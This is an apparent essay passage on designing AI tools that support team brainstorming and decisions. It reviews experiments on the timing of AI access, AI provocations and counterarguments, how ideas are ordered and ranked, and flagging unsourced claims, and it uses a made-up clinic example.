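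Some people could question a chatbot about the documents the whole time, while others could use it only for the first third of the time, only for the last third, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

| When people had the AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
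|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes to write, people who had the AI from the start wrote better essays than people who had to wait for it, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. The overall reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, although none of the differences between the four 30-minute essay scores was significant by itself.

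In this study, the only clear loss of memory was among people who had the AI throughout. People who got it late recalled slightly less than people who never had it, though that difference could be chance. Kewenig and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they cite the study as showing that people with enough time preserve their critical thinking and memory, and do better work, if they start without unrestricted access to AI.

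Early and late access can still be compared, because both groups had the AI for ten minutes and worked without it for twenty. Those who started with it seem to have settled on what it gave them. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not mentioned. Among people who started alone, those given 30 minutes made about two more of these arguments than those given 10, but the extra time made almost no difference among people who started with the AI. Few of them had pasted in its text, and many had only asked it to summarise or clarify the documents.

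Late access also made essays less one-sided than having no AI. People in both groups made about five valid arguments each, but the gap between the number for and against the offer averaged 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without AI. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added arguments for it once they could use the chatbot.

Results for producing ideas are similar, though writing without the AI first took longer. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people thought of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half used GPT-4 from the start, and half wrote three ideas of their own first. Those who wrote first ended up with ideas less like the AI's. They also had more ideas, but the difference in number narrowly missed statistical significance, and they spent over two minutes longer on the task. Each person's ideas were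 no more varied than those of people who used GPT-4 from the start.

Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, asked 196 students to improve a product. Students who used ChatGPT freely produced more creative solutions than students who worked alone or who thought of their own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve them, so a builder who looked only at this task would have chosen free access. Everyone then invented a product without ChatGPT. This time the students who had thought first did best, and those who had used ChatGPT freely did no better than those who had worked alone.

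A team with an hour should therefore start without the AI, while a team with ten minutes may be better off using it immediately. Zhi and colleagues suggest that software ask people how long they have. Any cutoff is a guess and must depend on the task. In their pilot, people with no time limit took about 20 minutes.

### Finished ideas, fragments or questions

*A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covered 61 studies. In 50 of them, the AI supplied ideas that were ready to use. The review found none that varied the balance between ready-to-use ideas and ideas meant to stimulate people's own.

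In *Productive vs. Reflective*, Xu, Konnova and colleagues (2025) gave 47 people brainstorming templates on a shared whiteboard, with no AI, with AI input step by step, or with AI input all at once. According to Kewenig and colleagues, people spent longer generating and revising ideas when the AI asked questions than when it produced material for them to review, and felt more confident in the process. They also thought more about the underlying problem and produced more practical solutions than people who had no AI. These results are encouraging, but each version had only about 16 people.

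The evidence for offering fragments is weaker. *Leveraging LLMs for Design Ideation* (2025) describes an app that offers prompts for thought, such as analogies. Ideas produced with the app got higher ratings, but its users also followed a structured procedure, and the researchers have not yet separated the effects of the app and the procedure.

The AI can also show people their own thoughts. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) describes writers who saw an AI summary of their draft and compared it with the summary in their heads. The review recommends that tools get users to write their thoughts down so they can compare them with the AI's output.

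Questions and hints aren't necessarily safer than answers. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, strategies seemed to harm people's later originality more than finished ideas did. The AI may do better to ask about things only the team can know, such as which patients miss the most appointments. The team can't answer that by applying a borrowed method, but it's only a guess that such questions avoid the harm.

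### Should it argue back?

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks AI should "challenge, not obey". In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (2025), he demonstrates a writing tool with no chat box. Short AI criticisms, which he calls *provocations*, appear beside the user's documents and outline. Users needn't act on them, and Sarkar counts it as a success when a user understands her work well enough to dismiss one with confidence.

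In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people shortlist either charities for grants or bad films for a family film night. An AI proposed criteria, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. Half the participants also saw a provocation under each criterion, pointing out a limitation or an alternative. Sarkar cites this study when he says that tools like this can reverse the loss of creativity, but he concedes in a footnote that the difference in the study was not statistically significant.

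Some of them said the provocations made them wonder what else they had missed. The group's shortlists varied more than the other group's, but with six people per task in each group, this could easily be chance. The group also scored no higher on questionnaires about reflection, and its members were less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.1 against 4.1 on a five-point scale). That last difference may also be due to chance, since this was one question among many. But the danger is plausible, because a suggestion that comes with its own criticism can look as if someone has already checked it. One participant compared the provocations to warning text he was used to ignoring.

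Counterarguments may be more useful in a group, where people often keep relevant knowledge to themselves. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when members agreed too quickly, all without knowing the candidates' ratings. The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

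The clinic team is in a similar position, since the nurse and the clerk know different things. But the experiment did not test the counterarguments alone, so the summaries or the prompts might have caused the gain. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from persuading a dissenter.

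Differences in rank complicate the design of these tools. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". AI counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. In another version, the AI also presented the junior's private objections as its own, and juniors took part more but felt less safe. A tool for the clinic should probably raise its own objections and let the clerk decide whether to voice hers.

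It is unclear how often the AI should object. Lee and colleagues had the AI speak every eight messages, while Córdova and colleagues let a model judge when an intervention would help. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) hypothesises that moderate challenge helps a group and too much overloads it. One junior interviewed for that paper felt less alone because of the AI's dissent, while another saw no point in making the effort if the decision came out the same. Waiting until the team has a favourite idea at least gives the AI something specific to argue against.

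### How many ideas, and in what order?

An AI can produce a hundred ideas almost as easily as ten. Terwiesch and colleagues reason that an extra idea can never have negative value, because people can discard it. This is true only if people do discard the bad ideas and reading them takes no time or effort.

If one idea in ten is excellent, a list of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one excellent idea, and a list of fifty is almost certain to. But a team with 20 minutes can spend two minutes on each of ten ideas, and only 24 seconds on each of fifty. If the team takes the first idea, its chance of getting an excellent one is 10% however long the list is.

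One suggestion is probably too few, since writers in Doshi and Hauser's study got higher ratings when they could ask for five ideas instead of one. Qin and colleagues set their ready-made prompts to return four short ideas at a time to avoid overloading people, but did not test other numbers. Four to six ideas, with more on request, seems a reasonable starting point for a test.

To get more varied suggestions, a builder could have the tool write each one for a randomly chosen type of customer, a method that made GPT-4o's product ideas more diverse in one experiment. The clinic's tool might write one suggestion for a parent without childcare and another for someone who works nights. The experiment measured only the AI's ideas, not what people did with them, so a team might still pick the familiar ones.

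The order in which the tool shows ideas matters too. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini, people anchored on the model's first suggestion even when the second was right. Showing each team member the ideas in a different order wouldn't prevent anchoring, but the three of them would at least anchor on different ideas.

If the team wants a ranking, the tool can build it from the team's priorities, as Drosos and colleagues' shortlisting system does. Users rate each criterion's importance as low (0.33), medium (0.66) or high (1), and a candidate's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. For example, text reminders might be cheap and quick to start, while a minibus helps patients without transport. If the team rates cheapness high, transport medium and speed low, reminders win by 1.33 to 0.66. If it rates transport high and both cheapness and speed low, the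 minibus wins by 1 to 0.66.

This shows clearly that the ranking depends on what the team cares about. But the AI still decides which ideas meet which criteria, and a score can hide a bad judgement. Drosos and colleagues call their own scoring method essentially arbitrary. It would be safer to have each member choose a favourite before any scores appear, though asking people to decide first has had mixed results elsewhere.

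### Marking the claims that need checking

A claim such as "Fees cut missed appointments by 40%" can be false, unlike a proposal such as "Charge a fee for missed appointments". An invented figure like the 40% might be what persuades the team to charge the fee.

Experiments on brainstorming can easily miss this problem. Qin and colleagues, for example, told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual. The councillor experiment suggests that the problem matters. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the AI throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for those who never had it.

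A tool could put each factual claim on its own line below the idea that depends on it. It could follow each claim with a link to the relevant passage, the words "no source found", or a note that the clinic's own records could answer the question. The link makes the claim easier to check, and the note reminds the team that it may have information the model lacks.

People may wrongly treat everything unmarked as safe. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface seem to have made people more confident in wrong answers, and a model that invents a figure may also fail to flag it. The labels should therefore report only what the software did, such as whether it opened a source, and avoid words like "verified". These labels might lead a team to check more, but that is a guess.

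### One hour at the clinic

The following session is invented. Both versions use the same model.

In the default chat, the manager types, "How can we reduce missed appointments?" The chatbot lists ten ideas, starting with text reminders. The fourth is a fee that "cuts missed appointments by 40%". Reminders sound sensible, so the manager asks for a plan, and the chatbot writes one with a timetable and sample messages. The nurse remembers that many of her 8 a.m. patients depend on a bus that arrives at 8:10. By then her colleagues are discussing the wording of the messages, and she doesn't mention the bus. They finish in 20 minutes, pleased with the result.

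In the purpose-built tool, the AI makes no suggestions for ten minutes while each person writes down three reasons why patients might not come. The manager writes that patients forget. The nurse mentions the bus, and the clerk mentions letters sent to old addresses. The tool then shows the notes side by side and asks which patients miss the most appointments. Nobody knows, so the clerk looks up the last 50 missed appointments and finds that 21 were before nine o'clock.

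The AI now adds five suggestions, each written with a different patient in mind. One is only a fragment, "a slot she can move without phoning", for a patient who looks after her father. The fee appears again, but the 40% figure is on a separate line marked "no source found". The manager searches for three minutes, finds nothing and crosses out the figure, but the fee stays on the list as an idea.

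Each person then picks a favourite, and two choose later appointments for patients who come by bus. The AI objects that this could take appointments from patients who need to get to work. The nurse suggests asking patients which times suit them, and the team settles on a one-month trial with a count of missed appointments before and after.

| Stage | Where the chat risks complacency | Where the tool risks complacency |
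|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | The team accepts that patients forget, because the first idea assumes it | People write three token reasons to get to the AI |
| Reading suggestions | Nobody asks what the ten ideas leave out | The team takes five imagined patients for all its patients |
| Checking facts | The 40% figure slips by in a fluent sentence | The team trusts every claim without a mark |
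| Choosing | The first sensible idea wins | People defer to a score built on the AI's judgements |
| Challenging the choice | The chatbot expands the plan without questioning it | Having answered one objection, the team stops looking for others |

The story is set up to favour the tool. A more talkative nurse would have mentioned the bus in the chat session too, saving the team 40 minutes. Perhaps patients really do forget, in which case the reminders were the right choice.

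### How to test the tool

A builder could randomly assign teams to the ordinary chat, the new tool, or the ordinary chat with the tool's steps printed on a sheet of paper. If the paper works as well as the software, the benefit comes from the steps, and the new tool is unnecessary. Adding a group with no AI would show whether the chat or the new tool is better than no AI help.

The test would need about 65 teams per version, or nearly 200 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one Córdova and colleagues found. For the same chance of detecting an improvement half that size, it would need about 260 teams per version.

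All the teams would work on the same imaginary clinic, and each member would get some facts that their teammates lack, as in the hiring experiment. The researchers could count how many of these facts came up in discussion. They would also plant a few flawed suggestions among the AI's ideas, such as one based on a false statistic and one that requires records the clinic doesn't keep. They should count both the flaws each team catches and the sound suggestions it rejects.

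Idea diversity needs measuring both within each team's list and across all teams that used the same version. It would also help to count the ideas the AI never suggested, much as Zhi and colleagues did with arguments, because a long and varied list might consist almost entirely of the AI's suggestions.

Clinic managers and patients could rate the final plans without knowing which version of the tool each team used. The researchers should first remove headings and other formatting, because a polished layout can make a plan look better than it is. The raters should also score the ideas each team rejected. Suppose one team's best idea scores 8 out of 10 but it chooses one that scores 5, while another team chooses its best idea, which scores 7. The first team was better at coming up with ideas but worse at choosing among them, and a tool that helps only with the former needs a different fix from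 one that helps only with the latter.

A few weeks later, every team would tackle a new problem, such as long waits for test results, without AI. This session is necessary because the group that did best with ChatGPT in Wong and Qiu's study lost its advantage without it. Participants would need good pay to come back, since only about half of those in Kewenig and colleagues' study answered a survey three days later.

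The builder should ask teams whether they liked the tool, because people won't use one they hate, but shouldn't choose a design based on their answers. In the councillor experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups whose essay scores differed widely. Córdova and colleagues tried two versions of their AI, one that wrote to the whole group and one that wrote to each member privately. People rated the shared version significantly higher on seven of eight questions, but with each version, 26 of 46 groups chose the right candidate.

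If the tool leads to better choices, the builder can find out which parts matter by removing them one at a time. The counterarguments would be a good part to remove first, since they take up the team's time and no experiment described here shows that they improve decisions by themselves.
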